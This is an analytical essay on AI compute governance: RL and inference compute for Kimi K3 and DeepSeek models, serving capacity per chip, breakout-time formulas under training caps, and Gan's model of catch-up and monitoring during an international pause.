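Moonshot trained nine complete models for K3, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and then merged them. It created 51,219,741 sandboxes across training and evaluation, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Model inference can take up about 98% of a sandbox's lifetime, so Moonshot built software that pauses the sandbox during inference.

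### How much compute the newer models used

None of the three 2026 models seems to come with a published figure for RL compute. For K3, the number of sandboxes allows a rough guess. At eight FLOP per active parameter, two to generate each token and six to learn from it, K3 needs about 8.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If each sandbox hosted one attempt of 100,000 tokens, the total would be:

51.2 × 10⁶ × 10⁵ × 8.3 × 10¹¹ ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

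That is 15 to 44% of K3's pre-training compute, depending on how many tokens Moonshot pre-trained it on. With attempts of 10,000 tokens, it would be 1.5 to 4.4%. The guess includes sandboxes used only for evaluation and omits tasks that need no sandbox, such as mathematics, so it could be too high or too low.

The estimates for 2025 models vary almost as much.

| Model | Post-training compute as a share of pre-training | Basis |
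|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5% | Chip hours implied by the published costs |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18% | Epoch AI's FLOP estimates |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 40% | Epoch AI's estimate for the model and the six-FLOP rule for K2 |
| Grok 4 | 43% | Epoch AI's estimates, if Grok 4 started from Grok 3 |
| Grok 4 | about 100% | A chart from xAI |

The last row comes from *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord. In a chart from Grok 4's launch video, the bar for RL compute was about as large as the one for pre-training. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. Even at the lower figure for Grok 4, xAI would have used 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on post-training, about 36 times the total training compute of Kimi K2 Thinking.

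### How well reinforcement learning scales

Ord argues that RL has needed little compute only because labs started with so little RL. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show how scores on the AIME mathematics competition rise with RL compute and with inference compute, the compute the model spends on each answer. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%, almost twice the gain.

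At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take two 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times the compute. This fits a curve OpenAI showed with o3, o1's successor, in which 10,000 times more RL compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%. Ord also compared RL with pre-training, using others' estimate that a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, helps about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does, matching that step would take a million times more RL compute.

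RL yields less information per FLOP than pre-training, partly because pre-training gives the model something to learn from every token, while an RL attempt of thousands of tokens may produce a single score. Ord estimates that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much.

The extra compute needed to scale up RL depends on how much a lab already uses for it. If RL compute is a fraction s of pre-training compute, multiplying RL compute by ten raises total training compute by a factor of (1 + 10s) ÷ (1 + s).

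| RL compute as a share of pre-training | Increase in total compute from ten times more RL |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 5% | 1.4 times |
| 40% | 3.6 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |

A lab at R1's 5% could therefore scale up RL tenfold with fairly little extra compute, while xAI could not. This favours labs that are behind, because they can still make the small increases in compute that the leaders have already made.

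Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that Ord's data is too thin to support a figure like 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and the slopes rest on a handful of points. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of total compute. Epoch cites an experiment by Khatri and colleagues in which scores rose with compute more than twice as steeply under a better recipe as under GRPO, though at a much smaller scale than o1's training. Epoch agrees with Ord that much of the gain from RL comes from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, which costs more each time someone runs the model.

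V4.1-Flash gives Epoch's objection some support. DeepSeek found that agent scores kept rising as RL continued, and the large gains over V4 came with better tasks and more compute but no new algorithm. Ord's curves describe one company's training on one kind of problem, so they couldn't show the effect of better tasks. Without a compute figure, nobody can tell how much of V4.1-Flash's gain came from better tasks and how much from more training.

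Moonshot's engineers agree with Ord that RL can't replace pre-training. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* summarises their argument that open models built on similar base models will converge as post-training methods improve, while the strongest closed models pull further ahead. That was one of their reasons for making K3 so much larger than K2.

### Reinforcement learning under a compute cap

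A cap on training FLOP has to specify whether it covers generating attempts as well as training on them. For ordinary RL, excluding generation makes only a moderate difference, because each token counts as six FLOP per active parameter instead of eight and a lab can train on a third more tokens. But if a lab generated 50 attempts at each task and trained only on the best one, the cap would miss 94% of the FLOP. Excluding generation would therefore encourage labs to generate more and train on less.

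Counting every attempt also raises the question of whether to include ordinary inference that later became an input to training. For example, DeepSeek built some of V4.1-Flash's tasks from sessions in which its employees and outside partners had used its models. A limit on chips avoids this question because it covers both inference and training, though a lab could still move chips from serving customers to RL.

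Suppose a cap allows 10²⁵ FLOP per training run. Pre-training V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴, so if post-training counts towards the same limit, DeepSeek has about 0.3 × 10²⁴ left, enough for RL on roughly 0.8 trillion tokens. If post-training counts as a new run, DeepSeek can use another 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for about 26 trillion tokens. Training ten specialist models up to the limit would bring the total, including pre-training, to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 11 times the cap, before DeepSeek merged them into one model.

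The cap would therefore need to count everything that went into the final model, including the models it learned from. This is hard to apply because an inspector would need the history of each of these models. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek combined the parameters of models from several RL runs and used the result to start new runs, and in the last stage it distilled more than 40 teachers into one model. The draft treaty by MIRI researchers has a separate limit for post-training, which would stop a lab from using a full pre-training allowance on each specialist.

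Strong open-weight models make training compute harder still to count. Anyone can download K3 and continue its training without repeating the 10²⁵ FLOP or more used to train it. If a cap counted that compute, almost any further training of K3 would break a 10²⁵ limit. If it didn't, every developer could start from a near-frontier base model without using any of its compute allowance. Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* how their company, Applied Compute, trained a coding agent from K3 within weeks of its release. The company had to redesign parts of its training software to handle a model of that size, so the work takes skill as well as chips. Moonshot has made some of this easier by publishing its sandbox software along with the weights.

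A small data centre could supply the chips needed. Moonshot reports that an RL experiment on texts of a million tokens fits on a few hundred chips, fewer than the 750 H100s at which the US rule of November 2026 applies to data centres abroad. At the 5% and 35% of peak performance assumed earlier, 300 H100s running for 90 days would average 14% of peak and deliver about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is enough for almost four million attempts of 100,000 tokens each, and equals 1–3% of K3's pre-training compute.

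How much a state would gain from more RL depends on what K3 lacks. K3 trails the best American models on research-level reasoning, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that an independent British test also found K3's cyber abilities far behind. More RL could probably narrow the cyber gap, because software can check whether an attack works. If K3's weakness in research comes from missing knowledge, a few hundred chips would help much less, because the state would have to pre-train a larger model of its own.

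## How inference compute adds capability that a training cap does not count

A cap on training FLOP does not count the compute used to run a finished model, but users can get better results by using more compute each time they run it. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or many copies can work at the same time. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* summarises Moonshot's view that compute before a model's release and compute after it are two separate ways to scale, and that developers of open models have recently advanced mostly through the second.

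### Longer reasoning

DeepSeek offers V4 in modes that reason for different lengths of time. In its tests, DeepSeek limited the models to 8,000 tokens of text without reasoning, 128,000 in High mode and 384,000 in Max mode. On Apex Shortlist, a set of hard competition math problems, V4-Pro solved 9.2% without reasoning, 85.5% in High mode and 90.2% in Max mode, so most of the gain came from letting the model reason at all.

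The two V4 models also show that compute at run time can replace some training compute. The six-FLOP rule puts V4-Flash's pre-training compute at about a quarter of V4-Pro's. The scores below come from *DeepSeek-V4*.

| Test | V4-Flash, High | V4-Flash, Max | V4-Pro, High | V4-Pro, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.4% | 34.8% | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| Apex (mathematics problems that earlier models had failed) | 19.1% | 33.0% | 27.4% | 38.3% |
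| Apex Shortlist | 72.1% | 85.7% | 85.5% | 90.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work on a command line) | 56.6% | 56.9% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 28.9% | 34.1% | 46.2% | 57.9% |

On the first three tests, V4-Flash in Max mode matched or beat V4-Pro in High mode. A cap of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training would have allowed V4-Flash and blocked V4-Pro, yet users could have got similar reasoning from V4-Flash by running it with more reasoning. Longer reasoning did not make up for V4-Flash's weaker factual recall or command-line work. V4-Pro also improved with more reasoning, so it stayed ahead on all five tests when both models ran in Max mode.

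DeepSeek measured in finer steps where the gains flatten for V4.1-Flash, which has an effort setting from 1 to 100. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek penalized each attempt for every reasoning token it used, with a smaller penalty at higher settings. Raising the setting from 25 to 100 made the answers about 2.5 times as long. It also raised the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, and the score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, from 66.0% to 74.2%.

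*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that settings of 60 to 80 get most of the maximum accuracy with less than half the tokens. Raising the setting to 100 makes agent runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for marginal improvements. The hardest problems are an exception. On Apex, the model's score rose from 25.3% at setting 25 to 65.6% at 100, while its answers grew from about 29,000 tokens to 86,000. The same change added 1.3 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions where the model was already close to its best.

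Agents' scores rise less smoothly with reasoning effort. When DeepSeek ran V4.1-Flash inside several coding programs, most of the curves had plateaus and dips. The choice of program mattered about as much as the effort setting. At maximum effort, the DeepSWE score ranged from 65.5% to 74.2% depending on the program. A developer can therefore get some of the same improvement from better software, without more reasoning.

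### Many copies at once

The simplest way to use many copies of a model is to have them all try the same problem. If each copy solves it with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance and 44 give 99%. This only works if there is a way to tell which answer is correct, so it suits programs, which software can test, much better than essays.

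DeepSeek used a version of this method for mathematical proofs. V4 wrote candidate solutions in ordinary language and discarded those that failed its own checks. An agent then used the remaining solutions to write formal proofs, which software can verify completely. DeepSeek reports that this approach scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates.

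Copies can also divide up a task. DeepSeek let one V4.1-Flash agent hand parts of a programming job to other agents that worked on the same files. It compared these teams with single agents on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from its compiled form. After one hour, 13.6% of the teams' attempts and 12.8% of the single agents' attempts were nearly perfect. After eight hours, the shares were 30.0% and 20.4%. The teams did no better with 12 hours than with eight. On FrontierSWE v2, a harder programming test, the teams scored 32.9% and the single agents 28.2% after 20 hours.

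The teams and single agents had equal time but not equal compute, so part of the gain comes from running more copies. DeepSeek calls the results preliminary and compared only the best team setups with the best single agents. The results are stronger evidence that extra copies can save time than that teams use compute efficiently.

Copies can also work on unrelated tasks, which increases the total amount of work done without improving any single answer. For a state that wants thousands of automated researchers or hackers, that total could matter more than the quality of the best answer.

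### How many copies a fixed stock can run

Each running copy needs chip memory for its KV cache, the stored keys and values of its earlier text, and enough calculation to produce tokens at a useful speed. The number of copies is the smaller of two limits:

memory limit = free memory ÷ cache per copy

compute limit = FLOP per second ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second per copy)

Efficient attention raises both limits. DeepSeek estimates that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's compute per token and 10% of its cache, while V4-Flash needs 7% of V3.2's cache. V4.1-Flash's main cache is about a quarter the size of V4-Flash's, at 890 bytes per token. These ratios imply that a copy with a million tokens of context needs roughly 51 GB of cache with V3.2, 5.1 GB with V4-Pro and 0.9 GB with V4.1-Flash.

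Take 64 H100s that work as one system, and assume the following:

- They have 5.1 TB of memory, of which 1.1 TB holds the model's parameters and working data.
- They reach 5% of their 8-bit peak while generating text, the figure assumed earlier for reinforcement learning. That gives 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.
- Every copy has a million tokens of context and writes 50 tokens per second.
- V4-Pro needs 1.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so V3.2 needs 5.6 × 10¹¹. V4.1-Flash needs 4 × 10¹⁰, which is two FLOP for each of its 16 billion active parameters plus the extra quarter that DeepSeek measured between 4,000 and one million tokens.

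For V3.2, the limits are:

Memory: 4,000 GB ÷ 51 GB ≈ 78 copies

Compute: 6.4 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (5.6 × 10¹¹ × 50) ≈ 230 copies

| Model | Memory limit | Compute limit | Copies on 64 chips | Copies on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78 | 230 | 78 | 12,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 780 | 850 | 780 | 120,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4,500 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 500,000 |

The same 10,000 chips can run ten times as many copies of V4-Pro as of V3.2, and about 40 times as many of V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek achieved these gains in about a year. Memory limits how many copies of V3.2 and V4-Pro the chips can run, so the tenfold gain between them equals the reduction in cache. If compute had been the limit, the gain would have been only 3.7-fold. Compute is the limit for V4.1-Flash because its cache is so small.

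This example uses a million tokens of context, where the savings are greatest. V3.2 cannot handle texts that long, so its row in the table is hypothetical and rests on DeepSeek's estimates of what it would need. The gain would be much smaller in most conversations, which are far shorter. But agents that work for hours do build up long contexts, and they would matter most for automated research. Other labs report similar savings. Moonshot, for example, claims that its linear attention lets K3 generate text up to 6.3 times faster at a million tokens.

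### Why memory matters more than peak speed

An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second but can read only about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so it has to do about 600 operations per byte read to keep its calculating units busy. Pre-training easily reaches that ratio, because the chip reads a parameter once and applies it to thousands of tokens at the same time.

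When a model writes an answer, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip can't calculate the tokens of one conversation in parallel. The chip reads each active parameter, does about two operations with it, and has to read it again for the next token. Serving 300 conversations at once would bring the chip back to 600 operations per byte, but each conversation needs its own cache in memory. In a mixture-of-experts model, the conversations also use different experts. The compute units therefore spend much of their time waiting for data.

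Labs have found several ways around this bottleneck. DeepSeek added a small model, DSpark, that guesses the next five tokens. V4.1-Flash checks several guesses together, so one read of its parameters can produce more than one token. V4.1-Flash also has a lookup table of 196 billion parameters that it can read from a server's ordinary memory. When an agent pauses, the system can keep part of the agent's cache on ordinary disks, in about an eighth of the space V4-Flash needed. A chip count doesn't include the disks or the ordinary memory.

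Peak speed is therefore a poor guide to how much inference a chip can do, and Nvidia's H20 is a clear example. The table uses Nvidia's specifications.

| | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 8-bit (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 296 | 15% |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB per second | 4.0 TB per second | 119% |

Counted by peak speed, a million H20s equal 150,000 H100s, but they can hold more caches than a million H100s. In the example above, each H100 does about 100 trillion operations per second while generating text. An H20 would need to reach a third of its own peak to match that, which is plausible because its memory is faster. A country could therefore have little training capacity by this count and still have a lot of inference capacity.

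A FLOP count can also overstate a country's capacity to run very large models, which need many chips joined by fast links. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 TB at 4 bits each, more than a server with eight H100s or H200s can hold. Moonshot recommends running K3 on systems of 64 or more chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. A country whose chips sit in separate eight-chip servers joined by slow links could have plenty of FLOP and still serve K3 poorly. Nvidia's GB300 comes in racks of 72 linked chips, so a single rack meets Moonshot's recommendation.

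### Moonshot's shortage after K3

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions on 19 July 2026, within days of K3's launch, according to Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026). The company said 48 hours of demand had pushed it close to its capacity limit. It kept its compute for existing customers and promised to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added more compute.

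The pause is direct evidence that a lab can train a near-frontier model and then lack the chips to serve everyone who wants it. Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* treats it as a sign of the limits Chinese companies face, and *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) connects it to China's difficulties with AI chips. Unemployment Labs estimates that training K3 may have needed only 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips. Serving a popular model can take many more, and those chips are needed for as long as people use the model.

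Some of the shortage resulted from Moonshot's own choices. Asianet News' *China's Moonshot AI Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions Amid Demand* reports that K3 launched with maximum reasoning effort as the default and that Moonshot planned to add lower settings later. If K3 responds to effort roughly as V4.1-Flash does, a lower default could have halved token use with little loss in performance on everyday tasks. Low prices also attracted users, and TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026) reports that demand exceeded Moonshot's expectations.

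Some AI services were already overloaded before July, and not only in China. When DeepSeek tested V4 against its competitors earlier in 2026, it left some results blank because the services for Moonshot's K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 were too busy to respond. It also dropped OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from the tests of very long texts because many requests to the model failed, though DeepSeek did not say why.

The pause is also better evidence about Moonshot than about how many people could use K3. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that open weights let other companies run the model on their own computing power. Once Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, cloud companies with far more chips could offer K3. A state that wanted to use such a model in secret could not rely on foreign clouds in the same way, so its own chips would limit it more.

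### Does run-time compute defeat a training cap?

Ord argued in 2025 that the growth of inference undermines rules based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a threshold works only while training compute is a good guide to what a model can do. If users can improve a model by using more compute when they run it, a model below the threshold can match one above it. Ord also expected developers to need fewer huge, power-intensive data centres, because they can spread inference over many smaller ones.

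V4-Flash supports his argument about thresholds, since longer reasoning made up for a fourfold difference in training compute on some tests. But the gains level off as reasoning effort increases. For V4.1-Flash, the last step in effort added little on most tasks, and more reasoning cannot supply facts that a model never learned. Run-time compute weakens a training cap most for hard problems whose answers are easy to check, such as competition mathematics and some kinds of hacking.

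One reply to Ord is that large-scale inference needs many chips, in large data centres that other governments can find. Serving millions of customers does take large sites, but a state wouldn't need one for a secret project if a few thousand agents were enough. In the example, 64 H100s run 3,200 copies of V4.1-Flash and draw only about 90 kilowatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip with its share of the server and cooling.

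The side with more chips can use the same methods, so it keeps its lead in the total amount of work it can do. A country with seven to 16 times as much suitable compute can run about seven to 16 times as many copies of the same model. It keeps much less of its lead in the quality of a single answer, because extra reasoning soon adds little and the country with fewer chips has enough compute for the early reasoning, which helps most. More chips would therefore give a country a larger advantage in automated research, where volume matters, than in a task that a state needs to solve only once.

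## Breakout time when efficiency is counted

Dividing the compute a forbidden system requires by what a state's chips can deliver per day leaves out better methods and the weeks a state needs before it can start training. The following formula includes both:

T = F + C ÷ (N × s × p × u × e)

- T is the breakout time.
- F is the fixed preparation time, in which the state gathers and connects its chips and gets its data and software ready.
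- C is the compute, in FLOP, that the forbidden system would take with a stated reference method.
- N is the number of chips the state has, and s is the share of them it assigns to the run.
- p is the peak speed of one chip, and u is the share of that peak the run reaches, or utilization.
- e is the efficiency factor. If the state's methods need a third of the compute that the reference method needs, e is 3.

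The term after the plus sign is the training time. Doubling any of the five quantities in brackets halves it, so doubling the efficiency of the methods shortens training as much as doubling the number of chips.

### A tenth of the chips, twice the time

Suppose the forbidden system requires 10²⁶ FLOP, about one and a half times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100. Each state assigns half of its chips to the run, reaches 35% of peak, as DeepSeek did in pre-training V3, and needs 60 days to prepare. For a state with a million chips, the training time is:

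10²⁶ ÷ (10⁶ × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 5.7 × 10⁵ seconds ≈ 6.6 days

A state with 1 million chips has a breakout time of about 67 days, of which 60 are preparation and about 7 are training. A state with 100,000 chips also prepares for 60 days but trains for 66, so its breakout time is about 126 days. It has a tenth of the chips but takes only 1.9 times as long, because preparation takes both states the same time.

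If the smaller state then finds methods that need a third of the compute, its training takes 22 days and its breakout time falls to about 82 days. The same methods shorten the larger state's breakout time only from 67 days to 62, because its training already took less than a week.

Once both states use the new methods, the larger state finishes only 20 days ahead instead of 59. Both breakout times also become shorter, which leaves other governments less time to notice a breakout and respond.

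| Chips | Breakout time, e = 1 | e = 3 | e = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 67 days | 62 days | 61 days |
| 100,000 | 126 days | 82 days | 67 days |
| 10,000 | 721 days | 280 days | 126 days |

Better methods can shorten only the training part of breakout time, not the preparation. Training makes up 10% of breakout time with a million chips, 52% with 100,000 and 92% with 10,000. With about 110,000 chips, training and preparation take equally long.

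The comparison is sensitive to the assumed 60 days of preparation. With 30 days, the smaller state would take 2.6 times as long as the larger one, and with 180 days it would take 1.3 times as long. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the time between planning a model and deploying it is growing as projects need more compute, which would make the number of chips matter less. But a state could collect data and write software before it left an agreement, since this looks like ordinary work. If both states had finished preparing by then, the smaller one would take ten times as long, the same as the ratio of their chips.

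### Very small stocks

Efficiency matters most to a state with few chips. Take one with 2,000, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3, and suppose it assigns all of them to the run:

10²⁶ ÷ (2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 1,650 days

With methods ten times as efficient, training would take this state about 165 days, four years less than before. The state with a million chips would save six days from the same gain.

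No sensible developer would start a training run of 1,650 days (4.5 years). Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that frontier training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, but runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile economically. One reason to avoid very long runs is that a developer who waits can use better methods. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, near the low end of published estimates, a state that waits w years needs 4.5 ÷ 3ʷ years of training. The total time, w + 4.5 ÷ 3ʷ, is shortest if the state waits about a year and a half and then trains for 11 months. It finishes after 2.4 years instead of 4.5. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the fastest plan is to wait a year and train for five months.

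The state could wait for better methods while complying with the agreement, as long as methods kept improving somewhere it could learn from. Its breakout time, counted from the day it left, would then be about 13 months (two of preparation and 11 of training), even though it had acquired no more chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, therefore does not rely on hardware limits alone.

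### Where the formula breaks

Utilization may be much lower than 35%. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a much smaller language model, reports that utilization averaged 21% in pre-training, with a peak of 31%, and was well below 10% in post-training. At 21%, the state with 100,000 chips would train for 110 days instead of 66. If a quarter of the 10²⁶ FLOP went to post-training at 10% of peak and the rest to pre-training at 35%, training would take 107 days, with more than half of that time spent on post-training.

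The formula also treats all chips as one machine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast internal links but very slow links to the outside. Such a group can run a language model for users but can't efficiently take part in a large training run. A state with 780 of these groups would have nearly 100,000 chips, and the formula would give it a breakout time of 126 days, which it could not achieve. The protection from slow links may weaken, because distributed training methods could let several sites, each with around 5,000 chips, carry out a large run together.

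A state whose chips have little memory or slow links may gain less from mixture of experts than the lab that published the method, either because it has to train a smaller model or because its chips spend more time waiting for data.

C covers one successful run, so it leaves out failed runs and experiments. If a run fails halfway and has to start again, a state with a million chips loses about three days and one with 2,000 loses more than two years. If the final run took a tenth of a state's research compute, roughly OpenAI's share by spending in 2024, the state would need about 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. Breakout would then take 126 days with a million chips and 721 with 100,000, a ratio of 5.7 instead of 1.9. A tenfold increase is probably too much, since chips sit idle more during experiments, but the calculation shows that chip counts are a better guide to breakout time when a state has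 to develop the training method itself.

Most efficiency factors also come from tests on smaller models. If a state expected a factor of 3 from a new method and got only 1.5 at full scale, 100,000 chips would need 44 days of training instead of 22. Under a cap on training runs, the state could not have tested the method at full scale beforehand without breaking the agreement. The efficiency factor e may also depend on the number of chips N. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that investment in compute also speeds up algorithmic progress, so a state with fewer chips would improve its methods more slowly.

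If the forbidden system already exists, the state may not have to train anything. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but can then run on only a few. He also argues that a state might be unable to prove it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. A state that kept a copy would have a breakout time close to zero, whatever its chip stock, so the formula applies only to systems the state does not already have.

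The choice of forbidden system can change the breakout time more than anything else. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a US–China agreement proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates that the two governments could track 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. ChinaTalk estimated that China had 2.8 million H100 equivalents, and 1.5% of that is 42,000 chips. By the formula, those chips could train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in about 79 days. Both estimates could be right, because the 79 days cover one training run with a known recipe, while the decade covers all the research needed to reach a far stronger system. The group is unsure about the decade. *Additional research for Plan A* calls its modelling of secret projects a best guess and says that many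 team members had different intuitions.

### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

The formula leaves out what one country learns from another. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this directly in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In the model, two countries agree to pause AI development, and the follower then secretly resumes. Gan calculates how long the follower takes to reach the level at which the leader stopped.

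The follower improves in two ways:

follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

The follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows and as its AI systems become more useful for research. The other term is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader, for example through distillation. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the follower catches up.

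Suppose the follower is six months behind and progresses by one unit a month, with 0.2 units from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. The gap is six units, so δ is 0.8 ÷ 6, or about 0.13 a month. If the follower kept up its speed after the leader stopped, it would close the gap in six months. But diffusion shrinks with the gap. If own research stays constant at a, the time to catch up is:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δ × gap ÷ a

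Here u, the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops, is 4, and the catch-up time is ln 5 ÷ 0.13, or about 12 months. A leader with a six-month lead therefore stays ahead for about twice that long after it pauses.

In Gan's full model, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start, and the follower also takes 12 months to catch up. That time shrinks during the pause because compute keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root. After two years, each country has 16 times as much compute and can do research four times as fast. A follower that breaks the agreement then catches up in 5.74 months, although it is no closer to the leader than when the pause began.

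The catch-up time falls by only about half because compute growth does not speed up diffusion. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), shows that growing compute also helps a lab that resumes after a pause, since the lab passes later milestones faster than it would have without stopping.

### How long an agreement pays for itself

Gan uses the catch-up time to work out how much monitoring an agreement needs. In his main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out without a timely response from the other. If the other country detects the breakout in time, it resumes too, and both get 1.0. Breaking out stops being attractive once the chance of timely detection, q, satisfies:

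3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q ≤ 2.5

This requires q to be at least 32%. Monitoring detects a secret programme at a steady monthly rate, so if the catch-up time is shorter, that rate must be higher to reach the same 32%.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Detections per month needed | Worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
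| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

In the example, each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing. Monitoring at a rate of one detection a month would cost each country 27, so neither will pay for a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 a month. That rate is enough to sustain the agreement as long as catching up takes at least 6.89 months, and the catch-up time falls below this in month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it means that enough monitoring is never worth the cost.

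The follower in this example needs no preparation time. If it needed 60 days and monitoring could detect the preparations, the leader would have about 7.7 months to respond at month 24, and the agreement would still be worthwhile.

The example also assumes that being overtaken is a serious loss in itself. In one of Gan's scenarios, the follower secretly advances from the start of a 36-month pause and passes the leader's frozen level, but the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after resuming work. The follower slows down once it is in front because it has nobody to learn from and its own research is slow. If only the final result matters, a 12-month catch-up time overstates the danger.

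### More compute or better methods for the follower

A follower that relies more on its own research catches up faster. Gan keeps the six-month lag and varies how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. The second column below compares the two countries' own research speeds at the same level of capability.

| Share from diffusion | Follower's own research speed relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | After 24 months |
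|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 5.74 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months | 3.55 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months | 2.60 months |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 months | 1.71 months |
| 0% | 1.00 (same compute) | 4.4 months | 1.22 months |

A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months even though it learns nothing from the leader. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for at the baseline cost.

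Gan's model has no efficiency factor, but there is a natural place for one. For a follower without diffusion that is six months behind, his equation for the start of the pause becomes:

catch-up time in months = 12 × log₂(1 + 0.293 ÷ κ)

The follower's research speed relative to the leader's, κ, is the square root of its relative compute. If the follower also gets e times as much useful research from each unit of compute, κ becomes √(relative compute × e). A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute catches up in 11.3 months if e is 1, 7.4 months if e is 3, and 4.4 months if e is 10, which is also how long a follower with equal compute and an e of 1 takes. Tripling e from 1 to 3 cuts the catch-up time by only about a third, because research speed grows with the square root of effective compute, while it cuts training time in the breakout formula by two-thirds.

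This factor should cover only methods that make research more efficient. The model's measure of capability already includes the progress that research produces, so counting that progress again would overstate the effect.

Efficiency also matters if an agreement freezes the number of chips. In the model, frozen compute would stop the catch-up time from shrinking. But if methods kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow threefold a year with no new chips, almost as fast as the fourfold yearly growth in compute in Gan's scenario. A pause on capability research should slow that progress but not stop it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that if companies could use their compute only to serve customers, their engineers would still make inference more efficient.

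### How much the 12 months depend on assumptions

Gan's model can't confirm that a follower needs 12 months, because he used that figure to set its parameters. He took it from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months and that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped. The group gives no calculation for either estimate, but reasons that much of China's progress comes from distillation and American algorithms.

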